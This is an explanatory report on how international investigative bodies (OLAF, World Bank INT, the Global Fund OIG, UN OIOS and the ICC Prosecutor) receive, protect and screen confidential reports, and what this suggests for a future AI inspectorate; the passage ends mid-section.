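# How international investigative bodies handle confidential reports, and what their record suggests for an AI inspectorate

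## Five international bodies and the reports they receive

The European Anti-Fraud Office (OLAF), the World Bank's Integrity Vice Presidency (INT), the Global Fund's Office of the Inspector General (OIG) and the United Nations' Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS) mainly investigate fraud, corruption and misconduct involving their own organisation's money and staff. The Office of the Prosecutor at the International Criminal Court (ICC) investigates genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and the crime of aggression.

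These bodies depend on people who come forward. The World Bank's *Why should I report a concern?*, a guide for the public, says that INT investigations "rely heavily on the information that we receive". A bookkeeper who notices invoices for medicine that never arrived, or a former soldier who knows who gave an order, may be the only source of the facts. Such people often have good reason to keep their names secret. The bodies therefore promise some form of secrecy, and then have to investigate, publish and hand over cases without breaking that promise. Their experience may soon be useful for overseeing artificial intelligence (AI). If governments agree on limits for AI and want an international inspectorate to check that everyone keeps to them, it will probably hear from insiders too.

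### Mandates and powers

| Body | Legal basis | Whom it may investigate | What it can compel | What it can do with a finding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLAF | Commission decision of 1999; EU regulation of 2013 | Firms and people who receive or owe EU money; staff and members of EU institutions | Unannounced access to EU offices and files; inspections of firms, with national authorities helping if a firm resists | Recommend recovery of money, discipline or prosecution; report crimes to the EU's public prosecutor |
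| INT | World Bank rules; clauses in the Bank's loans and contracts | Firms and individuals in Bank-financed projects; the Bank's vendors and staff | Audits of firms that accepted the Bank's audit clauses; cooperation from staff | Seek a ban on future contracts; feed a disciplinary case; send the evidence to national authorities |
| OIG | Charter approved by the Global Fund's Board | Grant recipients, their suppliers and others who handle the Fund's money | Records and interviews from people involved in the programmes | Agree corrective steps with the Fund's management; publish the report |
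| OIOS | UN General Assembly resolution 48/218 B | UN staff and the use of UN resources | Answers and documents from UN staff | Report to UN management, which decides on discipline |
| ICC Prosecutor | Rome Statute, a treaty | Individuals, heads of state included | Very little alone; judges issue warrants and states carry them out | Bring charges before the court's judges |

OLAF's powers come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU, Euratom) No 883/2013* (2013), which EU legislators amended in 2016 and 2020. It provides for external and internal investigations. External investigations concern firms and other recipients of EU money, who must cooperate. OLAF staff may inspect their premises and take custody of documents that might otherwise disappear. If a firm refuses entry, the member state's authorities must help OLAF get in, and they may first need permission from a national judge. Internal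 investigations concern the EU's own people, from junior officials to members of the European Parliament and the Commission. OLAF can enter an EU institution without notice and read any relevant file. It can also examine a private phone or laptop that an official uses for work if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that the contents are relevant to the case.

OLAF cannot punish anyone. It makes recommendations, and the institution or member state that receives one decides what to do about it. In 2025 OLAF concluded 209 investigations, issued 216 recommendations and asked others to recover €597 million. National courts must admit its reports as evidence, in criminal cases on the same terms as reports by their own administrative inspectors. OLAF must report any crime it comes across that falls within the remit of the European Public Prosecutor's Office (EPPO), a separate EU body that can prosecute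 fraud against the EU budget. Once the EPPO is investigating, OLAF may continue to investigate the same facts only to support the prosecutors, or alongside them if they do not object. In September 2026 the European Commission completed an evaluation of these rules and judged them broadly fit for purpose (OLAF, 2026).

INT began as a department in April 2001, and the World Bank appointed INT's first vice president in the 2008 financial year. It reports to the Bank's president and is overseen by the audit committee of the executive board, according to the World Bank's *Integrity Vice Presidency*. It investigates fraud, corruption, collusion, coercion and obstruction. INT has no police powers, and its authority over companies comes from contracts. A firm that wants Bank-financed work accepts the Bank's right to inspect its books, and risks a charge of obstruction if it then blocks the audit.

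INT needs less proof than a criminal court does. It considers an allegation substantiated when the evidence makes it more likely than not that the conduct occurred. The World Bank distinguishes this from "unsubstantiated" (too little evidence to prove or disprove it) and "unfounded" (no basis in fact), so an unsubstantiated report may well be true. The Bank's Office of Suspension and Debarment and its Sanctions Board then decide on the penalty, usually debarment, which bars a firm or person from contracts that the Bank finances. Debarment can also extend beyond the World Bank, because it and four other development banks have agreed to enforce one another's decisions. When the evidence suggests that someone broke a member country's law, INT also refers the case to national authorities, who have the power to act on it but are not obliged to.

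The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria pays for health programmes that governments and charities run. Its Board set up the Office of the Inspector General (OIG) in 2005, according to Friends of the Global Fight (2017), an American advocacy group that supports the Fund. The Global Fund's *Charter of the Office of the Inspector General* (2022) covers fraud, human rights violations, and sexual exploitation and abuse, and it applies to grant recipients, their subcontractors, and the local firms that the Fund hires to check on grants. The inspector general may copy their records and require them to give interviews. The Global Fund's *Office of the Inspector General* page grants access to physical sites only "as permitted under applicable arrangements", which leaves room for a government to object. The OIG has less power at the Fund's own headquarters than OLAF has in Brussels,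 because it must make a specific request to read employees' email, and the Fund's legal counsel first selects what is relevant.

The charter also states that the OIG does not "make judicial decisions or issue sanctions". The OIG finds facts, agrees on corrective steps with the Fund's management and publishes its final reports online.

The UN Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS), created by the General Assembly in 1994, is the UN's internal auditor and investigator. According to its *Activities of the Office of Internal Oversight Services* (2025), it is operationally independent but helps the Secretary-General oversee the organisation's staff and resources. In the year to June 2025 it investigated matters beyond the Secretariat in New York, including at UN-Women, the International Civil Aviation Organization and UNRWA, the agency for Palestinian refugees. Two of its investigations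 concerned OIOS itself. The UN's staff regulations require employees to answer investigators' questions. People outside the UN have no such duty, and OIOS cannot impose one. OIOS sends its reports to managers, who decide whether to open disciplinary proceedings.

The ICC works from the Rome Statute, which states adopted in 1998 and which took effect in 2002. The court can generally act when a crime took place on a member state's territory, when the suspect is a citizen of a member state, or when the UN Security Council refers a situation to it. High office gives no immunity under the statute. Anyone may send the Prosecutor information about such crimes, and under Article 15 the Prosecutor can use it to ask a panel of judges for approval to open an investigation. The office can then interview people who agree to talk and ask states for records, arrests and searches. Member states are legally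 required to comply, but the court has no police force to make them. If a suspect is brought to trial, the court itself can impose a prison sentence. The work of the other four bodies can lead to one only through a national court or another prosecutor.

### Names, tips and statements

The body that receives a confidential report knows who made it and promises not to reveal their identity, whereas even the receiving body does not know who made an anonymous report. People often confuse the two, and the bodies' public pages do not always make the difference clear. The Global Fund's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) carries the OIG's promise to "keep your identity confidential", which applies when the office knows the person's name. INT will look at complaints from people who wish to remain anonymous, though it asks them for an email address and suggests opening a new account for the purpose. Separately,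 it will treat a person as a "confidential witness" on request and undertakes not to disclose anything that may reveal their identity.

A known source is more useful to an investigator, who can ring back, ask how the source came to see the document, and check whether a grudge lies behind the story. The body can also protect a known source at work, which it can hardly do for someone it cannot identify. However, a name in a file can leak, or a court may order the body to hand it over. Anonymity removes that danger but leaves investigators unable to reply, unless the body runs a two-way anonymous channel, which lets them exchange messages with an unidentified reporter. Even with such a channel, the content of a report may reveal who wrote it. If four people attended the meeting it describes, the accused can start guessing without a name. The European Union's regulation still expressly allows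 OLAF to open an investigation on an anonymous report if it gives rise to sufficient suspicion.

Reports differ in another respect, namely what the author is asking for and what happens to the words.

- A tip is a piece of information that points investigators towards something. The giver may have it second-hand and need not want anything in return.
- A complaint claims that somebody did wrong and asks a body with authority to deal with it. The author can often expect an answer. An EU official who reports a suspected fraud to OLAF under the staff rules, for example, must hear whether OLAF will open an investigation.
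- A witness statement is a recorded account of what a person knows, which investigators take during an inquiry and may use as evidence.

The terms are used loosely, and INT calls everything it receives a complaint. But going from a tip to a statement is a big step for the person who takes it, because a statement becomes part of the proof. A tip can lead an investigator to documents that prove the point by themselves, and then play no further part in the case. OLAF makes a written record of each interview, which the witness can approve or comment on. In a trial, the prosecution must disclose to the accused the evidence against them and any evidence that helps them.

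Insiders face a further risk, because people who know a fraud well have sometimes taken part in it. Under OLAF's rules, a witness may get as little as 24 hours' notice of an interview, while a suspect normally gets ten working days' notice and a list of rights. If it emerges during the interview that the witness may be a suspect, OLAF must stop and start again under the stricter rules.

Intake, the first registration and screening of a report, comes before any of this. OLAF then decides whether the information justifies an investigation, a step it calls selection.

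### What a reporter has to fear

Retaliation is harmful action taken or threatened against someone because they reported wrongdoing or cooperated with an investigation. The obvious source is the employer, who can dismiss, demote or transfer the person, or not renew their contract. Staff of international organisations can lose more than other employees, because their residence permit may depend on the job. The organisation's legal immunity also generally keeps employment disputes out of national courts, so staff have to rely on procedures that their employer set up.

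Fear of this kind exists even among people whose job is to receive reports. Gillison (2014), writing for the investigative news site 100Reporters, obtained detailed results of an internal World Bank staff survey, in which INT employees were among the most fearful of speaking up about wrongdoing at the Bank. The survey is more than a decade old, and it measured fear rather than retaliation. Still, investigators know better than most colleagues what tends to happen to sources, so their fear is hard to attribute to ignorance.

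The other danger is the state, and for people outside the organisation it is often the greater one. A pharmacist who reports health ministry officials for reselling donated drugs lives under the government those officials serve. The police may side with the ministry, or a prosecutor may treat the report as theft of official documents. Leonard McCarthy, then the World Bank's vice president for integrity, said in GlobalCapital's *World Bank mulls witness protection scheme* that some sources gave INT useful information but wanted their identities hidden because they feared for their safety. INT had just had to stop one case because a witness was afraid. McCarthy was then considering a global witness protection programme.

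Both fears apply when a body refers a report elsewhere. OLAF's online reporting form warns users that it may pass information outside its competence or priorities to anti-fraud authorities in the member states. Reporters would usually want this, but not if they came to an international body to avoid those authorities. The regulation partly addresses this problem. When OLAF declines a case and sends the information to another EU institution, it must, where appropriate, agree with that institution on measures to protect the source, but that sentence of the regulation does not mention national authorities.

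### Policing one's own house, and investigating someone else's government

OLAF, INT, the OIG and OIOS mostly police things their parent organisations own or pay for, so those organisations have leverage that does not depend on anyone else's cooperation. The World Bank can refuse to do business with a company, the UN can dismiss an employee, and the Global Fund can change how it pays out a grant. Much of the evidence is in the organisation's own files, or in files it gained the right to see when it provided the money.

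The ICC Prosecutor has nothing similar to withhold. The suspect may be a general or a president who controls the police where the evidence is, and the government may have strong reasons to stall. Documents are harder to get, so the case depends more on witnesses, whom the suspect's allies can reach. The defence will normally learn who is testifying, even when the public does not, so confidentiality that OLAF might maintain indefinitely has to end, at least in part, before trial. Protecting a witness can mean moving a family to another country, because a transfer to a different department would not keep them safe.

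The distinction between these bodies is not sharp. OLAF needs national authorities when a firm refuses entry, some of the money the OIG traces passes through ministries, and McCarthy's witnesses feared for their safety even in cases about contracts. But almost every part of handling a source becomes harder when governments routinely, rather than occasionally, protect the person under investigation.

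An AI inspectorate is a proposed international body that would check whether states and AI developers keep an agreement on AI. Suppose the agreement capped the computing power used to train a model and required safety tests before release. Inspectors could visit data centres and read the records that companies gave them. They would have more trouble discovering that a company had split one large training run into pieces that each stayed under the cap, or had left a bad test result out of its file. Some of the company's engineers and testers would know. They might turn to an inspectorate because their managers had ignored them, or because they did not trust the national regulator to act against a company that the government wanted to succeed. They would risk losing their jobs, perhaps being sued for breaking a confidentiality agreement, and, if the state had classified the work, being prosecuted.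 How much an inspectorate could borrow from OLAF or INT would depend on the state's role in the breach. Investigating a company that had deceived its own government would be fairly familiar work, and national authorities would have reason to help. But if the government itself had ordered the breach, an employee who reported it would be in a position much closer to that of an ICC witness.

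## How reports come in

The route a person chooses for a report largely determines how much investigators will learn about them. In correspondence published online as *Fraudulent use of Agricultural Funds in Slovakia*, a member of the public asked OLAF how to report a suspected fraud. OLAF named three options: its Fraud Notification System for people who want to stay anonymous, an ordinary web form for people who give their name, and the post. OLAF also accepts reports by email. It designed only the Fraud Notification System for two-way anonymous communication.

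### OLAF's Fraud Notification System

Before 2010, OLAF took tips by freephone and email. It investigated anonymous tips too, but its initial screening of them was stricter because it worried about abuse. Investigators also had no way to question an anonymous writer. If a letter alleged that a mayor had steered an EU-funded road contract to his brother-in-law, they could not ask which of several contracts the writer meant, or whether the writer had seen the bids or only heard gossip.

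OLAF (2005) announced that it would build a web-based system for anonymous dialogue and invited companies to bid. The system opened four and a half years later, on 1 March 2010. In OLAF's *New system to report corruption and fraud anonymously* (2010), Nicholas Ilett, then acting director-general, said that some EU civil servants were wary of approaching the office directly despite their legal protection. The system let an official who was unsure how OLAF would treat an allegation talk to an investigator first and decide later how much to reveal.

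A user starts on the front page of OLAF's *Fraud Notification System*, where OLAF asks anyone who wants it to act to consider a secure dialogue with the official in charge, and says it will want details it can verify. The user ticks a box to confirm they have read the disclaimer and privacy statements, then clicks "Questionnaire" to open a form with set questions and a space for free text. At launch, the site was available only in English, French, German and Dutch, but people could write their answers in any EU language.

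The user also chooses whether to continue the dialogue. Someone who declines sends a single message, which OLAF cannot follow up. Users who want to continue register, and can later log on to the site to read any questions an investigator has left. OLAF compared the arrangement to a "blind" letterbox where both sides drop off messages. Since OLAF has no address for the user, it presumably cannot tell them that a question is waiting, so the exchange depends on the user returning to check.

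Administrative staff in OLAF's quality assurance team record every message. Selection staff analyse some of them, and investigators from the two operational directorates pursue some. OLAF limits access to staff who need the information and immediately deletes improper or pointless messages. It may keep personal data from the rest for up to 15 years after it dismisses a report or closes a case. This can include details that reporters give about themselves in the free-text box, such as a job title.

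OLAF promised in 2010 that nobody inside or outside the office could discover who an anonymous user was. Its list of the data it collects includes the questionnaire answers, any later messages, the chosen language, and the date and time, but not the user's IP address. OLAF credited the guarantee to "the latest technical safeguards" without describing them, so a reporter has to trust OLAF's word.

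OLAF also expected the dialogue to help investigators judge whether an anonymous report was credible, and to make the system harder to abuse. That is plausible, because a person who has invented a story must keep inventing consistent details when an investigator asks questions. But OLAF offered little evidence at the launch, saying only that several tips had arrived during the test phase and that some had led to further investigation.

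OLAF's Supervisory Committee, which monitors the office's independence, warns on its website that OLAF cannot guarantee anonymity after a case has gone to national or disciplinary authorities. This seems to contradict the promise of anonymity made at launch, since OLAF cannot pass on a name it never learned. The discrepancy may come partly from the common confusion between anonymous and confidential reports.

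But the warning makes sense for truly anonymous reports too. A national prosecutor may be able to question everyone who had access to a leaked file and seize their computers, and a disciplinary body may be able to look up who opened it. These authorities may also care less about protecting the source than OLAF does. The handover can come early, because OLAF may pass on a report it declines to investigate.

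An AI inspectorate would face the same difficulty, probably more acutely. Inspectors could do little with an anonymous claim that a company had exceeded a limit on computing power unless they could ask which data centre and which weeks the writer meant. But a precise answer might show that the writer was one of a handful of engineers.

### Portals and hotlines at the other bodies

The ICC Prosecutor's portal, OTPLink, takes in evidence as well as tips. Prosecutor Karim Khan launched it in May 2023 to replace several older systems, and the ICC described it at the launch as a single access point for witnesses, civil society and national authorities. According to Just Security's *Digital Evidence Collection at the Int'l Criminal Court*, a user can give an incident a name and a date, mark the place on a map, and upload up to 1,000 files, with nearly 4 gigabytes for each submission. A witness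 could send the original video of an attack straight from a phone. The system records how the office collected and handled the material, which helps prosecutors show that nobody has tampered with it. Machine-learning software helps staff review what arrives.

Anyone can use OTPLink, including people who want to mislead the court. Just Security suggested that a state might run a disinformation campaign through it, for example by submitting images in which one uniform had been digitally swapped for another. Investigators could detect this more easily if they could question the sender, but users may submit anonymously instead of leaving their name and contact details. Groups seem to have less choice. According to Dawn's *ICC sets up portal for submission of evidence of Israeli war crimes* (2024), the Prosecutor's office accepts collective submissions only if there is "an identifiable sender".

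When someone reports to the ICC without leaving contact details, its investigators are probably in the same position as OLAF's before 2010, with files but nobody to ask about them. According to the Coalition for the ICC's *How to file a communication to the ICC-Prosecutor*, the Prosecutor's office tells senders when it ends its analysis because their information gives too little guidance on whether to proceed, and it may reconsider if new information turns up. A sender who can't be contacted might have the missing document and never learn that the office needed it.

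World Bank (2005) listed a 24-hour hotline among the sources of the allegations the Bank received, but the Bank now describes its online Integrity Complaint Form as the best way to reach its Integrity Vice Presidency (INT). The form includes guide questions and accepts supporting documents. According to the World Bank's *What happens when I submit a complaint to INT*, the reporter receives a reference number, and anyone who registers as a user can log in again to add information.

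The Bank requires even anonymous reporters to leave a working contact, so INT can exchange messages with them, but they must protect their own anonymity. A separate email account hides a reporter's name from colleagues who can read the usual account, but it does much less against an employer who monitors the office network or a government that can demand records from the email provider. OLAF's message box does not require an account with an outside company. Neither arrangement can protect someone who writes from a computer that their employer monitors.

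OIOS and the Global Fund's OIG both run hotlines. The OIG takes reports at a hotline email address and through an online form called I Speak Out Now. The form belongs to a training site of the same name, with case studies, animated videos and quizzes on the kinds of wrongdoing that affect the Fund's grants. The training could matter as much as the form, because a clinic's storekeeper may not know that a supplier's "commission" is something to report. Emails to the hotline show the sender's address, so anyone who wants to email anonymously needs an account that does not identify them.

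Language also affects who can use these channels. OLAF accepts reports in all 24 official EU languages. The ICC's six official languages include Arabic, Chinese, Russian and Spanish, but the Coalition for the ICC, a network of organisations that support the court, advises senders to use English or French if they can. The Prosecutor's office may attempt an informal translation from other languages. In 2023 OTPLink's interface was only in English, which few victims in villages in Darfur or Myanmar could read.

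The office had tried harder with Afghanistan, making a form in Dari and Pashto. But Just Security found that few people besides interested lawyers and civil society groups knew about the form, and found no sign that the court had ever advertised it inside the country.

The OIG's reporting channels are in English, French, Spanish and Russian, but it also audits grants in Angola and Mozambique, where the official language is Portuguese. According to the Global Fund, only 2% of the OIG's 52 full-time staff, or about one person, speak Portuguese. That person may be able to translate a report from Mozambique, but the reporter would first have to submit it through a channel in another language.

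The ICC's security requirements are a further barrier. OTPLink refuses connections from devices and browsers that lack modern encryption, because submissions may be highly sensitive. The ICC advises people who cannot connect to update their software or try another device or network, and says a firewall or virtual private network (VPN) may be the cause. Many people use a VPN to hide their browsing from a hostile government, and some may have to switch it off to reach the court. The ICC also accepts letters at a post office box in The Hague.

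The four channels below also differ in the help they offer and in what they promise about identity.

| Channel | Help for the reporter | Promise about identity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fraud Notification System, OLAF | Structured questionnaire | Nobody can discover who an anonymous user is |
| OTPLink, ICC | Advice on devices and browsers | Encryption protects the sender's identity on the way to the court |
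| Integrity Complaint Form, World Bank | Guide questions; advice on opening a separate email account | INT will not reveal the identity of people who ask to be confidential witnesses |
| Hotline and I Speak Out Now, Global Fund | Case studies, videos and a practical toolkit | The OIG will keep the reporter's identity confidential |

The promises cover different risks. The ICC's assurance about encryption covers a report only while it is being sent to the court, not what the accused may later see. The World Bank's assurance applies only if the reporter asks for it. In the other version of its guide, however, the World Bank says it "will not disclose information that may reveal your identity", with no request needed. Someone who relied on that version might not think to ask for confidential-witness status.

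The Global Fund's promise is the plainest and probably the most reassuring, but it is harder to keep than it sounds because the OIG cannot fully control what a national court or a determined ministry does with a case. OLAF's warning about handovers may deter some people from reporting, but they need that information before they decide what to write.

### Firms that report themselves

Bribery often has no innocent witness. The person who paid and the person who took the money both have reason to keep quiet, so a hotline does little unless one of them can gain by talking.

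In February 2005 the World Bank announced plans for a program that would reward companies for disclosing their own misconduct, similar to schemes in the United States, the European Union and Australia. It launched the Voluntary Disclosure Program (VDP) on 1 August 2006 (World Bank 2006). INT, then called the Department of Institutional Integrity, ran it. By then the Bank had publicly debarred more than 330 firms and individuals, and the program offered others a way to avoid the same sanction.

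Firms, charities and individuals could apply if the Bank was not already investigating them. Pascale Dubois, the program's acting manager, and Jason Matechak, a lawyer in private practice, described a stricter test in the trade journal International Government Contractor, under which an applicant could not be under active investigation "in any relevant jurisdiction". Either rule makes sense, because the Bank would gain less from a confession to something it was about to prove. An applicant submitted an entry form, then a data sheet about its corporate structure, any past investigations by national authorities and any links to Bank staff. After a preliminary meeting, it could sign the standard terms, which it could not negotiate and which also bound the companies it controlled.

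World Bank's *Voluntary Disclosure Program (VDP) Terms & Conditions* set out the timetable that followed.

| Step | Time allowed |
| --- | --- |
| The firm lists every Bank-related contract signed or in effect in the past five years | 30 days after joining |
| The Bank reviews the list | 30 days |
| The firm marks each contract as tainted by misconduct or untainted | 60 days |
| The Bank checks the untainted contracts if it wishes, and both sides agree an investigation plan | 90 days |
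| The firm investigates the tainted contracts and reports | 6 months, unless the plan sets another period |
| The Bank verifies the report | 12 months, which it can extend |
| An outside monitor reviews the firm's conduct each year | 3 years |
| The terms stay in force after the last review | 2 years |

If every step took its full time and nobody asked for an extension, a firm would be bound for a little over seven years.

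The firm paid for its own investigation. According to Dubois and Matechak, it had to preserve and review emails, bids, payment records and agency agreements, and interview current and former staff, agents and contractors who might know something. Two witnesses had to be present at each interview. The final report had to identify the people involved. To verify it, the Bank or an investigator it hired first checked at most 30% of the tainted contracts, then checked others if the results were unsatisfactory. The firm also paid the Bank's external costs for verification, though the Bank could lend some participants technical expertise.

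The obvious weakness was that the firm itself first sorted its contracts into tainted and untainted. A company could admit to some small bribes in one country and list a contract with a large bribe as untainted. The Bank had the right to investigate the contracts listed as untainted too, with full access to premises, staff and records, but it had to pay for that itself and finish within 90 days. That is a short time to investigate a contractor with dozens of projects in different countries. The program therefore relied heavily on the firm's fear of being caught lying.

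Within 60 days of joining, the firm had to show the Bank its internal anti-corruption rules and change them where the Bank asked. After verification, it hired a compliance monitor approved by the Bank. Each year for three years, the monitor wrote a report and sent it to the firm and the Bank simultaneously. The Bank could order unannounced visits if it had a reasonable basis to suspect new misconduct. Because a monitor who depends on the firm for income has a reason to be lenient, the terms limited the firm's influence. The firm could not choose a monitor it had worked with before, dismiss the monitor without the Bank's consent, or give the monitor other work for two years afterwards. It also could not use lawyer-client privilege to keep the monitor's findings from the Bank.

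In return, the Bank agreed not to sanction the firm for past misconduct the firm disclosed. The firm could keep bidding for Bank-financed work, and the Bank would not publish the firm's name. Within the Bank, normally only INT, the Bank's lawyers and its president knew that the firm was participating. The Bank kept the right to sue for breach of contract.

A participating firm that paid new bribes, withheld or destroyed evidence, or failed to carry out its compliance program faced a mandatory ten-year debarment, which the World Bank could announce publicly. The same applied if the firm disclosed a danger to health or safety and then did nothing to remove it. The firm had 30 days to answer the accusation, and the Bank's sanctions body decided the case. A firm would not be debarred because an employee broke the rules for private gain and hid it from management, provided that the firm reported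 the matter and dealt with it. In 2011 the Bank described its normal sanction as a debarment of at least three years, with release depending on reform, so a firm that joined and lied was worse off than one that stayed out and was caught.

This bargain depends on the Bank's control over future contracts. An AI inspectorate would have no contracts to award, so it would need to offer something else to a developer that discovered it had broken a limit and wanted to come forward. It might agree to recommend a lighter penalty, for instance, but the developer's government would have to honour the agreement.

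The firm most needed secrecy from the officials it had bribed, and there its protection was weakest. The Bank wanted to use the disclosures against corrupt officials, so it gave governments the names of bribe takers, as Dubois explained in CorpWatch's *Firms admit paying bribes in World Bank program*. The terms required the Bank to use its best efforts to prevent anyone from identifying the firm as the source, but an official accused of taking money for a bridge contract can usually work out who paid it. The Bank would normally give the firm 14 days' notice before passing information to a member country, but the firm had no veto. The Bank also stated that it could not provide witness protection for the firm's employees or their families.

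A clerk who described a bribe to INT could ask it to hide his name from his employer, but in an internal investigation the employer itself interviewed him. The Bank undertook to try to keep witnesses' identities confidential. This might have protected the clerk from outsiders, but it could hardly protect him from the firm, which already knew who he was.

### Support, criticism and the program today

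Transparency International, an anti-corruption organisation, supported the program. Its *Statement on the World Bank's Voluntary Disclosure Programme* argued that contractors knew first-hand which officials took bribes, and that governments could combine the contractors' disclosures to find weak points in their own systems.

Patricia Adams of the campaign group Probe International saw the program as an amnesty. In the Bretton Woods Project's *Bank anti-corruption framework* (2006), she objected that it protected bribers from debarment, helped the Bank conceal its own negligence or complicity, and undermined justice in countries where bribing a foreign official is a crime. Her first point is correct, since the Bank offered exemption from debarment.

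Her third point is partly right. The program gave no immunity from criminal prosecution, and a national authority that found the evidence on its own could still bring a case. But it would get little help from the Bank. Dubois and Matechak wrote that if, for example, the US Department of Justice asked about companies suspected of foreign bribery, the Bank would not disclose data on participants, because it had to protect their physical safety. The program's terms allowed disclosure where the law required it, but the Bank expressly kept its legal immunities.

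How much this mattered depended on whether prosecutors were likely to act. Frank Vogl, a founder of Transparency International who welcomed the program, told CorpWatch that less than a handful of the 36 countries that had ratified the OECD's convention against foreign bribery had undertaken any investigations or prosecutions. If he was right, the program took away fewer criminal cases than Adams feared, at least at first. But debarment would then often have been the only punishment a briber had reason to expect, and participants escaped it.

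Adams's second point, about the Bank itself, is harder to settle. The Bank had lent the money and supervised the projects, and because it kept the disclosures confidential, outsiders could not check whether a firm had described carelessness or worse among the Bank's own staff. Beatrice Edwards of the Government Accountability Project, an American advocacy group, called the program useful but thought its five-year limit on what firms had to disclose made little legal sense. Countries were still repaying, with interest, loans for projects that the participants had corrupted, so in her view the damage was continuing.

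According to CorpWatch, firms making early disclosures told the Bank they had provided cash, luxury travel, cars and school fees for officials' children. They did this to win contracts, to get contracts amended and then to be paid what they were owed. Dubois called the number of participants "healthy" but gave no figure, so outsiders could not tell whether the program had attracted a few firms or a large share of the Bank's contractors. The Bank could have published the total without naming the firms.

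It is unclear whether the program still admits firms. The World Bank's *Sanctions System* lists the 2006 terms among its legal documents, and the Bank's *Sanctions Proceedings and Settlements in Bank Financed Projects* (2023) still takes a definition from them. But the Bank would need to keep the terms in force even if it had stopped taking applications, because it can seek the ten-year debarment for misconduct that comes to light after a firm has left the program. The list of policy documents on INT's World Bank page omits the program.

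Since at least 2011, firms have also been able to negotiate a settlement with INT, either during an investigation or later, until the Sanctions Board decides their case. This suits companies that the VDP turned away because INT was already investigating them. The Bank's general counsel must approve each settlement, and another official checks that the agreed sanction is broadly in line with the Bank's guidelines. Cooperation may reduce the penalty, but the Bank publishes the names of the firms and people it sanctions, so a firm that settles may lose the public anonymity that the VDP offered to those who came forward before an investigation began.

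## How reports are screened and how many prove true

These bodies investigate only a small share of the reports they receive. In the year to June 2025 the World Bank received 4,268 complaints and opened 65 investigations into firms and people outside the Bank. The other complainants may still have been honest. Some probably wrote to the wrong body, and others may have told a true story that nobody could check, or described a loss too small to justify a year's work.

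### The tests at intake

The Global Fund's OIG assesses every allegation for credibility, verifiability and materiality, and generally investigates those that pass all three tests and fall within its mandate. An allegation is credible if it is likely to be true, which depends partly on whether the writer was in a position to know. It is verifiable if investigators could find evidence for or against it. For example, if a storekeeper writes that a supplier delivered 400 boxes of malaria tests and billed for 600, an investigator can compare the invoice with the delivery note and the stock cards. If the storekeeper writes only that the supplier and the district health officer "have an understanding", he may be just as right, but investigators have little to check.

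Investigators can also prove part of a case but lack the evidence to settle the rest. In Malawi the OIG established that a vehicle supplier had issued fake invoices during anti-malaria spraying campaigns in 2020 and 2021, and that finance staff at the grant recipient had made fraudulent payments. The records were so poor that the OIG could not tell whether other spending on vehicle hire had followed the rules.

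Materiality, or whether the matter is important enough, is probably the test most likely to disappoint reporters, because the OIG can believe a story and still decline to investigate it. Materiality also affects whether the OIG publishes its findings. In 2025 it closed eight substantiated cases without publishing a report because, according to the Global Fund, the findings were immaterial or someone had already dealt with them. In one of these cases, a senior official at a local organisation had demanded sexual favours from people in the programme in exchange for preferential treatment. Presumably someone had already dealt with that case, since money is a poor measure of the harm.

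An AI inspectorate could adopt the first two tests almost unchanged, but it would need its own standard of materiality. A training run slightly over a computing limit might do no damage and still be material if the developer did it to see whether anyone would notice.

According to OLAF (2026), it can receive anything from a short anonymous email to a complete legal dossier from a partner authority. Selection staff check whether the matter falls within OLAF's mandate and whether there is "sufficient suspicion", the threshold in the EU regulation. They then give an opinion to the Director-General, who decides whether to open an investigation. In 2025, OLAF had more contact with the European Public Prosecutor's Office during selection so that the two offices would not duplicate work.

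At intake, the UN's OIOS decides whether to investigate a report itself, refer it to another part of the Secretariat, redirect it to an outside organisation, or file it for information. A referral makes sense when, for example, a department could settle the reported dispute, unless the person who reported it was trying to avoid that department.

The ICC Prosecutor has to decide whether to investigate a whole situation, such as the violence in one country over a certain period. Article 15 of the Rome Statute requires the Prosecutor to analyse the seriousness of the information received, and lets the office ask states, UN bodies, non-governmental organisations and other reliable sources for more. The Prosecutor must then find a reasonable basis to proceed, which under the statute involves three questions:

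- Is there a reasonable basis to believe that someone committed a crime within the court's jurisdiction?
- Would a case be admissible? Broadly, it must be grave enough, and no state with jurisdiction may be genuinely dealing with it.
- Are there substantial reasons to think that an investigation would not serve the interests of justice?

An accurate, detailed and easily checked report can still fail screening. A video of a police officer murdering a prisoner is strong evidence of a crime. But the murder is a crime against humanity only if it was part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, and the sender may not know of any other killings.

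### The latest counts

The table below gives the latest annual counts for the other four bodies. It omits the ICC because hundreds of people may write about the same war and the Prosecutor makes one decision about it. The World Bank figures come from *The World Bank Group* (2026), a summary of the Bank's annual report by the law firm Mayer Brown. The Bank published that report in December 2025, according to the World Bank Group Sanctions Board Secretariat's *Sanctions Board Insights* (2026).

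| Body and period | Received | Left after a first sorting | Investigations opened | Opened, as a share of everything received | Opened, as a share of what was left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OIOS, July 2024 to June 2025, without peace operations | 1,036 reports | – | 241 | 23% | – |
| Global Fund OIG, 2025 | 416 complaints | – | 25 | 6% | – |
| OLAF, 2025 | 4,961 pieces of information | 1,142 selections | 254 | 5% | 22% |
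| World Bank INT, July 2024 to June 2025 | 4,268 complaints | 371 "actionable" complaints | 65 | 1.5% | 18% |

Of the reports it did not assign for investigation, OIOS referred or redirected 508 (49% of all reports), filed 250 (24%) for information, and was still reviewing the remaining 37 (4%).

These percentages are a poor basis for ranking the bodies because they depend on which reports are counted. The share of all reports received that OIOS investigates is about 15 times the World Bank's. But most of the Bank's complaints drop out in the first sorting, presumably because many have nothing to do with its projects. The Bank investigates 18% of the actionable ones, which is not far from OLAF's 22% of selections. The OIOS figure rises just as much, to 46%, if the reports it passed to someone else are left out.

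The "pieces of information" that OLAF counts also differ in kind, and some come from professionals. The European Court of Auditors, which audits the EU's accounts, passes on suspicions of fraud that it comes across. In 2025 OLAF began 16 selection cases from the Court's reports and opened four investigations. That share, a quarter, is barely higher than the share for all selections, although 16 cases are too few to prove anything. If auditors' reports do little better than the public's, the reason may be that auditors send OLAF every suspicion they have, however weak, while members of the public have usually had to overcome some fear or inconvenience to write.

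The bodies also investigate different kinds of cases. OIOS completed 176 investigations concerning the UN Secretariat in the year to June 2025. It classed 135 of them under organisational culture, a heading that includes staff misconduct, 39 under procurement and the supply chain, and two under protection against retaliation. Looking into how a manager treated a subordinate may take a few interviews and a search of emails. Tracing a bribe through a contractor's subsidiaries in three countries takes much more work, so an office that handles such cases can open fewer investigations with the same staff.

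Each body also uses "opened" in its own way:

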